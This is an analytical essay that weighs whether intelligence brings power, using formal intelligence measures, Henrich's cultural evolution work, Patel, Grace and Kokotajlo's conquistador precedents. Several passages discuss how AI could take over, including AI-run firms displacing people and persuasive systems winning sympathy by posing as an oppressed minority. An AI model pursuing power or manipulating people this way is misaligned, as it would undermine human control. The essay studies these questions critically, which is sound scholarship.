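Carlsmith asks what made it possible for humans to create Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, an open pit in Utah about a kilometre deep. His examples concern deliberate control, which is different from having a large effect. Corals have built reefs visible from space without planning them. It is hard to see how anything except mental ability could explain a particle accelerator. But Carlsmith says that humans have this power collectively, and that one person with no education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He adds that our control of other species is limited, and gives the difficulty of ridding a city of rats as an example.

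The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the comparison from the perspective of the less intelligent species and calls it the gorilla problem. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible* that the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick quotes in *Domination*, Russell says that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell thus adds the point that a species can produce its own successor and lose control of its future without anyone intending it.

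Butterick questions whether something that dominated people would need to be intelligent. He expects it to be "brutally stupid", more like an advertising network that has learned to manipulate its audience than like a genius. He may be right, but this doesn't contradict the second premise, which is that intelligence gave humans control, not that only intelligence could have. If stupid systems can dominate people too, they are an additional danger.

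### What separates people from mice

Cegłowski's brilliant acquaintance who spent his days playing video games looks like a counterexample to the claim that intelligence brings power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections of this kind in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, one of the web pages that accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that nerds don't run the world, but they use "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice, not nerds from jocks. Their definition covers an orator's skill at moving a crowd to tears and a soldier's skill at aiming a rifle, since charm comes from the brain just as algebra does.

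Brains also keep us breathing, and it would be odd to call that intelligence. The comparison with mice excludes breathing, because a mouse's brain controls it too. But the definition is still so broad that almost any mental explanation of human success supports the second premise, even the explanation that humans are good at copying their elders.

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, which is predicting the world and steering it towards particular outcomes. They compare this to defining an engine as anything that turns another form of energy into motion, from a rocket to a hamster's muscles. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than almost any individual can, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, but each works only in its own narrow domain.

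We can score predictions objectively. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance of rain. If we score her by the probability she gave to whatever happens, an honest forecast earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points on average. Claiming to be certain of rain earns 0.8, so this rule rewards exaggeration. If we use the logarithm of the probability instead, a mistaken claim of certainty loses her infinitely many points, and she does best by saying 80%. AI developers train models with this logarithmic rule. Good forecasters tend to agree because they are all predicting the same world.

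Two agents can be equally good at steering and still aim for opposite results, as equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war do. Training a system to steer better therefore doesn't make it steer where its developers would like, so the danger argument needs a separate step about aims. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a superintelligence that only made predictions would be a safe alternative, because prediction can involve steering. For instance, predicting how a new material will behave may require planning and carrying out experiments.

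Some critics complain that a definition based on steering equates intelligence with power without argument. We can see how much the two ideas differ by looking at attempts to measure intelligence mathematically.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter start from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make it exact, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action.

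One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which wins half the time. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads will come up in 81% of rounds. A player who notices this and changes her guess will do much better than one who doesn't. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up how well an agent would do in every environment of this general kind:

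$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as the coin game. It gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
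- *V* is the total reward that agent π can expect, on average, in environment μ.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.
- 2 to the power −*K*(μ) is the weight the environment gets, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards from all the environments, and Υ is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

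There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits those four numbers just as well, but it gives 58 as the fifth.

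The weights strongly affect how agents rank. Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and so weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simplest one and nothing in the others scores about 0.113. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simplest and a perfect 1 in both of the others scores only about 0.095, although most people would probably call it more versatile.

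The measure has one advantage for thinking about power. Every agent faces the same environments from the same starting position, so its score reflects only how well it chooses, not inherited wealth or a large army.

Nobody can calculate it, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains why. To be sure we had found the shortest program for an environment, we would have to know which shorter candidates run for ever, and Turing proved that there is no general way to tell.

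The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. AIXI is an idealised agent designed to get the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that changing the reference machine used for scoring can bring AIXI's score as close as we like to the minimum, and the score of any agent that a computer can run as close as we like to the maximum.

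Even with a sensible reference machine, the score mostly reflects performance in very simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's performance in environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determines its score, although almost all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, too few to describe a stock exchange or a war. We could change the weights, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a family of measures that allows any nonnegative weights. But someone would then have to decide how much a stock exchange should count compared with a chessboard, and that decision could determine which agent was rated more intelligent.

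### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that applies to a single result. We list the possible outcomes, rank them by how much the agent wants them, and count how many are at least as good as the one it got:

$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

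A safe with ten switches, each either up or down, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. If only one opens the door, a burglar who opens it has reached the best outcome out of 1,024, which is 10 bits of optimization power, one for each switch. Reaching any of the best 32 outcomes would be 5 bits, because 1,024 divided by 32 is 2⁵. Twenty bits would mean hitting a target of about one in a million, and the more bits there are, the harder it is to explain the result by luck.

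The burglar gets 10 bits whether he worked out the combination, found it on a note under the carpet or bribed the owner. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised this problem by asking what distinguished intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains, so using up a fortune to open one safe wouldn't count for much. But the number of bits doesn't reflect the resources used or the range of domains, so on its own it is closer to a measure of power than of intelligence.

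The number also depends on what would have happened anyway. According to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), we need a default probability for each outcome, at least when there are infinitely many, and the bits then measure how unlikely a result at least this good was by default. A commenter gives the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. To score the two cases properly, we have to know how much harder it is in the desert, which is close to what we wanted to measure. Rankings also leave out how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes is always worth about 0.6 bits, whether it is nearly perfect or nearly a disaster.

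Yudkowsky accepts that we can't calculate exact figures for most real problems and offers the idea as a standard for judging practical methods. Nobody could list every possible outcome of an election campaign, let alone rank them. We therefore can't use either measure to calculate how much more intelligent a person is than a chimpanzee, or at what score a machine would become dangerous. We know without a formula that people are better at planning than chimpanzees, but without one we can't use the comparison between species to work out how much power a given increase in intelligence brings. Any argument about machines has to be made without that figure.

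### From chimpanzees to machines

The argument about machines extends the comparison: machines could stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. This assumes that human brains aren't the limit of possible intelligence, and there is little reason to think they are. Brains are limited in size and energy, as discussed earlier, and Carlsmith notes that nerve signals travel at no more than a few hundred metres a second, about a million times slower than light. Human groups with good technology can do far more than individuals, but they still rely on brains with these limits.

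It also matters how hard it is to increase intelligence further. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that human evolution doesn't look like an "intelligence fizzle", in which each equal gain in ability takes many times more effort than the last. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, appeared about four million years ago, *Homo erectus* about two million years ago, and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago. If the second step had been ten times as hard as the first, it should have taken about twenty million years, but it took less than two million.

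Yudkowsky himself calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified". Years are a poor measure of how much work evolution did, since that also depends on population size and the strength of selection. Without a scale for intelligence, we can't tell whether the two steps were equally large.

A simpler version of the argument compares the brains of humans and chimpanzees with what each species has achieved. A human brain is a little over three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts. Yet at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees live in the wild, all in Africa, while there are more than eight billion people, and twelve people have walked on the Moon. If a modest difference in brains can lead to such a large difference in outcomes, machines might not have to be vastly more intelligent than we are to become far more powerful.

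"Modest" may be misleading, because size is only the most visible difference. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours, so how a brain is organised must matter a great deal. Large brains also took a very long time to produce results. Skulls of our species from about 300,000 years ago held brains roughly as large as ours, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. This delay shows at least that large brains weren't enough by themselves, and those who think human power comes mainly from culture that builds up over generations rely heavily on it.

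The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises the separate problem that humans and chimpanzees are a single case. If greater intelligence generally brought control, we would expect to see this among other animals too. But chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them. There is no sign that the cleverest animal in a forest usually controls the forest. The post suggests that humans crossed a threshold that other animals didn't, and leaves open whether there is another between humans and machines.

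A threshold fits these cases better than a smooth relationship between intelligence and power. If all that matters is crossing the threshold, machines that crossed it would join us there, and being further past it might give them much less power over us than crossing it gave us over chimpanzees. One commenter on the post puts the threshold at the ability to make better weapons than other animals have. A bow is enough to beat a leopard, but a machine would face opponents who already have bows and many other weapons.

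A large difference in speed might make up for the lack of a second threshold. Another commenter imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual. Life might feel like that beside machines that thought thirty times faster, and after a few such days the world would be very hard to follow.

The more intelligent side doesn't win every kind of contest, either. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel will beat a cleverer one who understands that they will crash if neither swerves. The cleverer driver could use the same tactic, but only by doing it first.

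### Extinction without a contest

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the comparison between species altogether. Agüera y Arcas also defends the view that life and intelligence are computational, so one can fully accept the first premise and still doubt that intelligence leads to domination.

Their target is the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe that this helped to cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species disappeared, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues argue that when one species does destroy another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the climate or habitat.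 They say that none of these applies to AI as it stands:

- AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and raw materials.
- It can't physically hunt anyone, and governments can refuse to give it control of weapons.
- Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build and how they power them.

They add that a superintelligence would presumably understand that it needed people, so mutual dependence is more likely than war. They accept that this could change if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, but they expect that to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene.

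The example of the plants shows that a species can destroy others without being intelligent or controlling anything. It leaves open whether a species with enough intelligence would gain control. Defenders of the comparison reply that differences in intelligence rarely decided which species survived because they were usually too small to outweigh other advantages, and that humans are the exception. Rhinos are much stronger than people, but people brought them close to extinction without any hostility toward them, partly because some believed that their horns worked as medicine. So it isn't very reassuring that extinctions are seldom contests between species, since one species can destroy another while pursuing something else.

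This reply is convincing about humans and rhinos, but it depends on the difference in intelligence being large enough, and nobody can say how large that is. When a leopard kills a chimpanzee, a defender can always say the gap was too small. It is equally unclear whether the gap would be large enough between people and a machine somewhat better than them at most things.

The argument from mutual dependence is also incomplete, because being needed protects a species from extinction more than it protects its freedom. People depend on chickens and keep more than twenty billion of them, so chickens are in no danger of dying out, but they have no say in how they live. People who run power stations are in a better position, because they know that others need them and they can refuse to work.

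## The objection that power comes from culture, trust and institutions

Many critics of the second premise say that people are generally powerful because of what earlier generations left them and what other people let them do, and that any one person's intelligence matters much less. The bargaining power of people who run power stations, for example, has little to do with how clever they are.

### Starving beside a creek full of fish

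*The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, makes the best-known case for the importance of earlier generations. Henrich argues that people on their own are nearly helpless in the wild, and that our species dominates the world because members of human groups learn from one another and pass on what they know, forming "collective brains". This produces cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and tools that build up over generations beyond what any one person could invent.

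Henrich and McElreath illustrate this in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* with a disastrous expedition. In 1860 Robert Burke, William Wills and two companions, King and Gray, set out from Cooper's Creek in central Australia for the north coast, with camels, a horse and twelve weeks' food. The round trip took about sixteen weeks, and Gray died on the way back. When the other three reached their base camp, the support party had just left.

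They now had to live off the land. They failed to trap birds or rats, and they never worked out how to catch the fish in the creek, although the local Aboriginal people often gave them some. They copied one local food, a bread made from a fern called nardoo. But nardoo is poisonous unless it is prepared properly, and the explorers didn't know how to do that. They ate what seemed to be plenty of it and grew steadily weaker. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in.

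Henrich and McElreath say the planning could not have been more extensive, whereas the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* blames bad planning and poor leadership as well as misfortune. The planning helps explain why the men ran out of food, but not why they couldn't find any in a place where other people ate well.

Some explorers starved in Arctic regions that the Inuit considered rich hunting grounds. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Henrich's book quotes his account of what an Inuit seal hunter has to know. The hunter finds a breathing hole under the snow, smells it to check that a seal still uses it, and covers it except for a small gap. In the gap he puts a piece of down, and when a rising seal moves it, he drives in his harpoon without seeing the seal. To cook the seal, he needs a soapstone lamp, oil from blubber and a wick made from the right moss. For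 drinking water, he has to recognise sea ice old enough to have lost its salt. *The cultural niche* (2011) concludes that no individual is clever enough to work out everything needed to survive in even one habitat.

Culture also explains how one species came to live almost everywhere. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), Henrich compares people with ants, which adapted to different environments by splitting into 14,000 species. People moved into the Arctic by inventing kayaks and snow houses. If knowledge has to build up slowly, we should also expect a long delay between large brains and farming.

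The explorers had only weeks to solve problems that local people had worked on for centuries, so their failure shows how slow individual reasoning is, but not what it can eventually achieve. Henrich also describes how Mexican cooks soaked corn in a solution containing burnt seashells, which prevents a vitamin deficiency. Europeans adopted the corn without the soaking, and about three million Americans later fell ill, of whom up to a hundred thousand died. Scientists didn't identify the missing vitamin until 1937. For four centuries, tradition did better than reasoning. But once researchers studied the illness systematically, they found its cause within a few decades and could also explain why the soaking worked, which no cook had been able to do.

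### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If people owe their success to learning from others, they should be unusually good at it from an early age. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours. The physical tasks included remembering where a reward was, comparing quantities and choosing a tool. The social ones included following someone's gaze, understanding a gesture and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it.

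| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children were ahead only on the social tasks, and chimpanzees were three times as likely as the children to get the reward with a stick. If human brains were better at everything, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues infer that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these skills to learn most of the others.

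The result allows other explanations. Herrmann and colleagues point out that the children also beat the chimpanzees on some physical tasks, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden (85% against 61%). The human advantage may therefore be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The tests may also miss important differences. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tests, despite having much smaller brains.

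Age is also a problem, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and their brains had years left to grow. Human adults are far better than any chimpanzee at physical reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues attribute that later advantage largely to what children absorb from their culture, but a test of two-year-olds can't separate the effects of culture from those of a maturing brain.

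### Why copying is not enough

The anthropologist Alan Rogers proved that copying does not benefit a population if it only spares people the trouble of finding things out for themselves. Henrich and McElreath explain his model, which works roughly as follows.

Suppose that knowing which mushrooms are safe gets a person 10 units of food, and that finding out for herself uses up 4, leaving her with 6. A copier uses up nothing and gets 10 whenever the person she copies is right. While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has up-to-date knowledge, so copiers do better and copying spreads. But as it spreads, more people copy other copiers, and few of them notice when different mushrooms become safe. Copying spreads until copiers are right only 60% of the time, so they also average 6 units. At that point, people have the same amount of food on average as they would if nobody had ever copied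 anyone.

Copying raises the average only if it lets people build on earlier discoveries or makes it easier to learn for oneself. In both cases somebody still has to learn directly from the world. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and simple computer programs produce virtual artefacts. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could, but people's ability to reason was also important to the innovations. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* also gives individual intelligence a key role in cultural evolution, because people have to invent ideas and choose which ones to copy.

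Learning from others is a mental ability, and mice have little of it, so culture and intelligence are not rival explanations of human power. Henrich's evidence is compatible with the second premise if "intelligence" includes this ability. It counts strongly against the narrower claim that humans took over the world because individuals were good at solving problems by themselves.

### What a machine would inherit

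A machine wouldn't have to start from nothing, as a lone human in the wild does. Language models train on an enormous written record, and identical copies can pool what they learn. A stranded traveller with a chatbot on her phone could ask how to prepare nardoo. Grace (2022) sets out the objection at length in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, but her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at using humanity's accumulated knowledge and at coordinating.

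She also gives reasons for doubt. People pick up a lot by copying habits, and some knowledge exists only in objects. A factory's owner benefits from its builders' know-how even if nobody wrote it down. The lesson of Rogers's model also applies to machines, since a system that only absorbed the written record would fall behind whenever the world changed. It would have to make discoveries too, and sharing everything immediately may not be ideal for that. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, populations did best when people could easily learn from others but were only partly connected, which lets different groups pursue different ideas.

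Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the world. Bob's advantage comes from other people's discoveries and from institutions such as banks. If Bob were twice as clever, he could buy more of the technology that everyone else has, but his technology wouldn't be twice as good.

Research also depends on many people working together. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. So we shouldn't expect a machine slightly cleverer than von Neumann to build better weapons than a whole society can. Grace mentions an exception for problems that depend on the best single mind. If no mathematician can solve a certain problem, then society can't solve it either, and a machine only slightly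 better than the best mathematician could outdo everyone. It is unclear how many of the problems involved in gaining power are like this.

Grace's argument is convincing for one machine slightly above human level, but much less so for a very large number of them working together. Even Grace says that a set of systems more capable than a million human civilisations could probably take over the world.

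### Stalin and the physicists

People rely on others for cooperation as well as knowledge. A president can order an air strike because pilots obey orders that come through the right channels. They wouldn't obey a cleverer person who phoned the air base. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), a podcast host who often interviews AI researchers, bases his objection on facts like this in his May essay, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*.

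Patel begins with his own definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out to him that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person alive, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Hardly anyone thinks of superintelligence as a better version of Stalin. But if we define intelligence as skill with abstract concepts instead, physicists don't run the world, so it has little to do with extreme power, which Patel suspects may be more closely related to height.

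Patel thinks games such as Go mislead us about power, because their rules reward strategic reasoning and exclude almost everything else. In real life, he argues, power comes mostly from having enough authority and trust that many people will work with you. Trump is powerful because he heads a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel accepts that a machine could have a politician's skills and drives. But he claims that developers currently make AI more intelligent by training it on valuable tasks such as programming, and that skill at these tasks has little to do with power.

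The example of Stalin doesn't quite fit the definition. Legg and Hutter's formal version compares agents that start from the same position in many environments, whereas Stalin's orders mattered because he ran a state. Nobody knows how well he would have done as a farmer or a prisoner, which we would need to know to judge his intelligence by this definition.

Authority also explains what a ruler's power consists of, but not how he got it. In 1922 Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party, a job that many of his colleagues regarded as dull administration. He used its influence over appointments to fill the party with people who owed him their careers. By the end of the decade he had defeated Leon Trotsky, whom many considered far more brilliant. Stalin was better at judging which office mattered and whom he could use, and these are mental abilities in the broad sense. He was also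 lucky, since many people with similar skills were shot.

A commenter on Patel's essay asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The answer is almost certainly no, which suggests that powerful people need a fair amount of intelligence, even if they don't need the most. Another reader argues that a machine could combine a great physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for people, which hardly any human does. Companies have good reason to try to build such a machine, since they pay for salesmanship and negotiation as well as programming. But social skills are harder to train than programming, because tests can check a program within seconds, while it can take years to find out whether a negotiator made a good deal.

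### Groups of clever people

Patel accepts that intelligence leads to power, but he thinks it does so through groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty and lies in an unmarked grave. But eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. Patel adds that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals, while national average IQ correlates strongly with how well countries do, because intelligent societies save more and cooperate better. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because many of the national averages come from small or unrepresentative samples. Good schools and nutrition also raise test scores, so wealth may cause high scores as well as result from them.

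Institutions determine much of what a group can do with its members' abilities. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) says that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn a mindless mob into a wise crowd. A patent office, for instance, gives an inventor a reason to publish a design that others can then improve.

Patel expects companies run by AI to outcompete everyone else in the usual capitalist way, rather than a single AI to outwit everyone. If those companies did, they would end up with most of the money, factories and contracts, and people could lose control of the economy even without a dramatic takeover.

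Grace argues that large companies already pursue goals with abilities far beyond any individual's, and often seek power, yet we don't expect them to destroy humanity. But today's companies consist of people, who can go on strike, leak documents or refuse an illegal order. A fully automated company would still need the cooperation of customers, suppliers and regulators, but without employees it would be much harder to restrain from within.

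### Keeping capability from turning into power

If power depends on what other people grant, perhaps they can refuse to grant it to machines. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take roughly this position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. People today have nearly the same biology as people thousands of years ago but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor say that those who fear superintelligence assume a capable enough system will become powerful whatever anyone does, and so focus on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want to focus instead on keeping capable systems from becoming powerful.

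Grace describes how people might keep power from machines. A person's power depends heavily on whether she has a job, can own property, can vote and is listened to. AI systems don't have these rights, and the money they earn goes to their owners. People also have reason to distrust them, because nobody fully understands how they will behave. Like Trevithick, a machine could be very good at its work and still gain nothing from it.

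The need for human trust and institutional support is a real obstacle to turning intelligence into power, but only as long as people maintain it. Suppose one bank lets an AI approve loans in a minute, while its competitor waits a week for a human to check each one. Unless the AI makes expensive mistakes, customers will move to the first bank, and the competitor will come under pressure to use an AI too. If it does, both banks will have given a machine some authority for good commercial reasons. Grace also imagines persuasive systems that win sympathy by claiming to be an oppressed minority. So capability doesn't automatically bring power, but that doesn't mean people will withhold power from capable machines.

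### Test scores, incomes and chief executives

We can measure how much narrow intelligence helps individuals within a society. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) combined studies that tested people's intelligence and later recorded how they had done in life. A correlation of 0 means that test scores don't help predict a result, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. A later chapter (Strenze, 2015) gives a correlation of 0.56 for education, based on nearly 85,000 people. For income, the 2007 analysis found a correlation of only about 0.2. It also found that test scores were not overwhelmingly better than school grades or parents' social position at predicting success.

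According to a textbook from Macmillan, Jay Zagorsky (2007) followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years and found a slightly higher correlation between test scores and income, 0.30. If test scores and incomes both followed a bell curve, people with an IQ of 130, who score higher than about 98% of the population, would on average be at about the 66th percentile for income with a correlation of 0.2, and at about the 73rd with 0.3. Many people with ordinary scores earn more than they do.

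Income is also a poor measure of power, since a dentist may earn more than a government minister. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer come closer to measuring power in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), which uses the Swedish military's tests of more than a million young men and looks at which of them later ran companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Almost none of the men who scored at least that high ever ran a large company. The median chief executive was in the top 5% on a combined measure of cognitive ability, height and traits such as emotional stability.

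These figures support Patel's view that other traits matter a great deal, but they don't show that intelligence matters little. If half of the chief executives came from the top 17% of men and half from the other 83%, a man in the top group was about five times as likely to become one as a man outside it. Some of that advantage may come from better schooling or richer parents rather than intelligence.

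Defenders of the second premise say that we can't learn much from comparing people, because people are so similar. Height helps in basketball, for example, even though it may do little to predict which professional players earn most. Grace doubts that people are so similar, because the range of human ability is wide at least in chess. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while the gap between amateurs and random play may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points. Chess programs also took decades to get from amateur play to beating the world champion.

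But a wide range of skill in chess doesn't imply an equally wide range in the abilities that matter for power, and nobody has a scale for measuring those. The data on individuals show that a small advantage in narrow intelligence brings a small average advantage in income and position. They can't show what a very large advantage would bring, because no human has ever had one.

### One word with several meanings

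The danger argument fails if "intelligence" changes meaning partway through, as "light" does in "Feathers are light, and what is light can't be dark, so feathers can't be dark". Its claims about machines and about human history must both be true under the same meaning of "intelligence".

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Can machines exceed people in it? | Did it give people control? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at abstract and technical problems | Very probably, and in some areas they already do | Only in part, and mostly through groups |
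| All the mental abilities that separate people from mice | Plausible, but judgement in long projects and winning trust are open questions | Very probably, along with bodies that could make use of it |
| The ability to achieve goals in the real world | Unproven, since it includes overcoming resistance | Yes, almost by definition |

For the kind of skill in the first row, the evidence about machines is good, but the evidence that it gave humans control is weak. Toddlers do no better than chimpanzees on many physical problems, clever explorers have starved, and the people who run the world are mostly not physicists.

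The last row has the opposite problem, because it requires much more evidence than a high score in mathematics. Machines would also have to win trust, recover from setbacks and achieve their goals while people try to stop them.

The argument is most likely to succeed if it uses the broad sense in the middle row. That sense includes learning from others, charm and political judgement, so the examples of Henrich's explorers and Patel's physicists don't refute the claim about humans. We can also test machines for each of these abilities. Results so far are mixed. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at engineering than at judging evidence.

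A machine might not need every ability on the list. If it lacked charm, for example, it could use its technical skill to earn enough money to hire charming people. Such substitutes make it hard to say exactly which human abilities a machine would need to match, but anyone whose argument relies on one has to explain how it would work.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

If power rests on trust and institutions, a small group of outsiders who have neither should be unable to take over a large society. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this has happened several times. His 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* discusses three conquests:

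- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. By August 1521 he had brought down the Aztec Empire, which ruled millions of people.
- Francisco Pizarro had 168 men in 1532 when he captured Atahualpa, the ruler of the Inca Empire, who had an army of tens of thousands nearby.
- Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, which gave Portugal control of key ports around the Indian Ocean.

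The Europeans had steel, horses, ships, guns and experience of earlier conquests, but they were not more intelligent than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo infers that an AI might not need an enormous advantage to take over either. These cases only partly support the second premise. They suggest that power can change hands quickly, but the Europeans' advantage came mostly from the cumulative culture that Henrich describes.

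Critics reply that the conquerors had help that an AI might lack, most obviously from disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac and a large part of the population. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Without these epidemics, either conquest might have failed. But disease can't explain Albuquerque's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. However, he took ports rather than empires, and he had the support of the Portuguese crown.

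Local allies were at least as important. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attributes the Spanish victories largely to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons. At the siege of the Aztec capital, Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of native allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans had fought him when he first arrived and later joined him for their own reasons. Albuquerque also had local help when he took Goa.

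The Spanish conquest of Mexico supports Patel's claim that power comes from getting many people to work with you, but it makes his conclusion less comforting. Cortés had no authority in Mexico and didn't speak any of its languages. He learned about local quarrels through interpreters, and within months he had found local allies to fight beside him. The alliance served both sides at first, but after the war the Spanish ruled Mexico.

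Pizarro's case shows that authority can be a weakness. Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying him after his capture and delivered a ransom of gold and silver large enough to fill rooms. Because so much depended on one man's orders, whoever held him could use the empire's institutions. A society whose officials can refuse an order is harder to take over in this way.

Three successes are also weak evidence of how often such attempts work. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, whose weapons and background were much like those of Cortés's men. The expedition found no empire to capture and not enough allies or food, and only four of its men reached Mexico.

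Knowing what to expect also helps. When Pizarro reached Peru, he could draw on reports of how Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of either man.

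## Whether thinking alone can overcome the limits of the world

However clever Atahualpa was, he could not have worked out by reasoning alone what Cortés had done in Mexico. Somebody has to observe the world before anyone can reason about it, and observing takes time, equipment and often other people's help. Several critics of the argument for AI danger think the need for observation would hold back a superintelligence far more than the argument's defenders expect.

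### Kelly on "thinkism"

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he accepts that machines will probably become cleverer than people, but says "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough data. Somebody has to run experiments, which can go no faster than the cells do. Similarly, physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

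Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that simulating the cells instead would not remove the need for experiments, because a simulation can run faster than real cells only by leaving something out, and people must then experiment on real cells to check whether the omission matters. He adds that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

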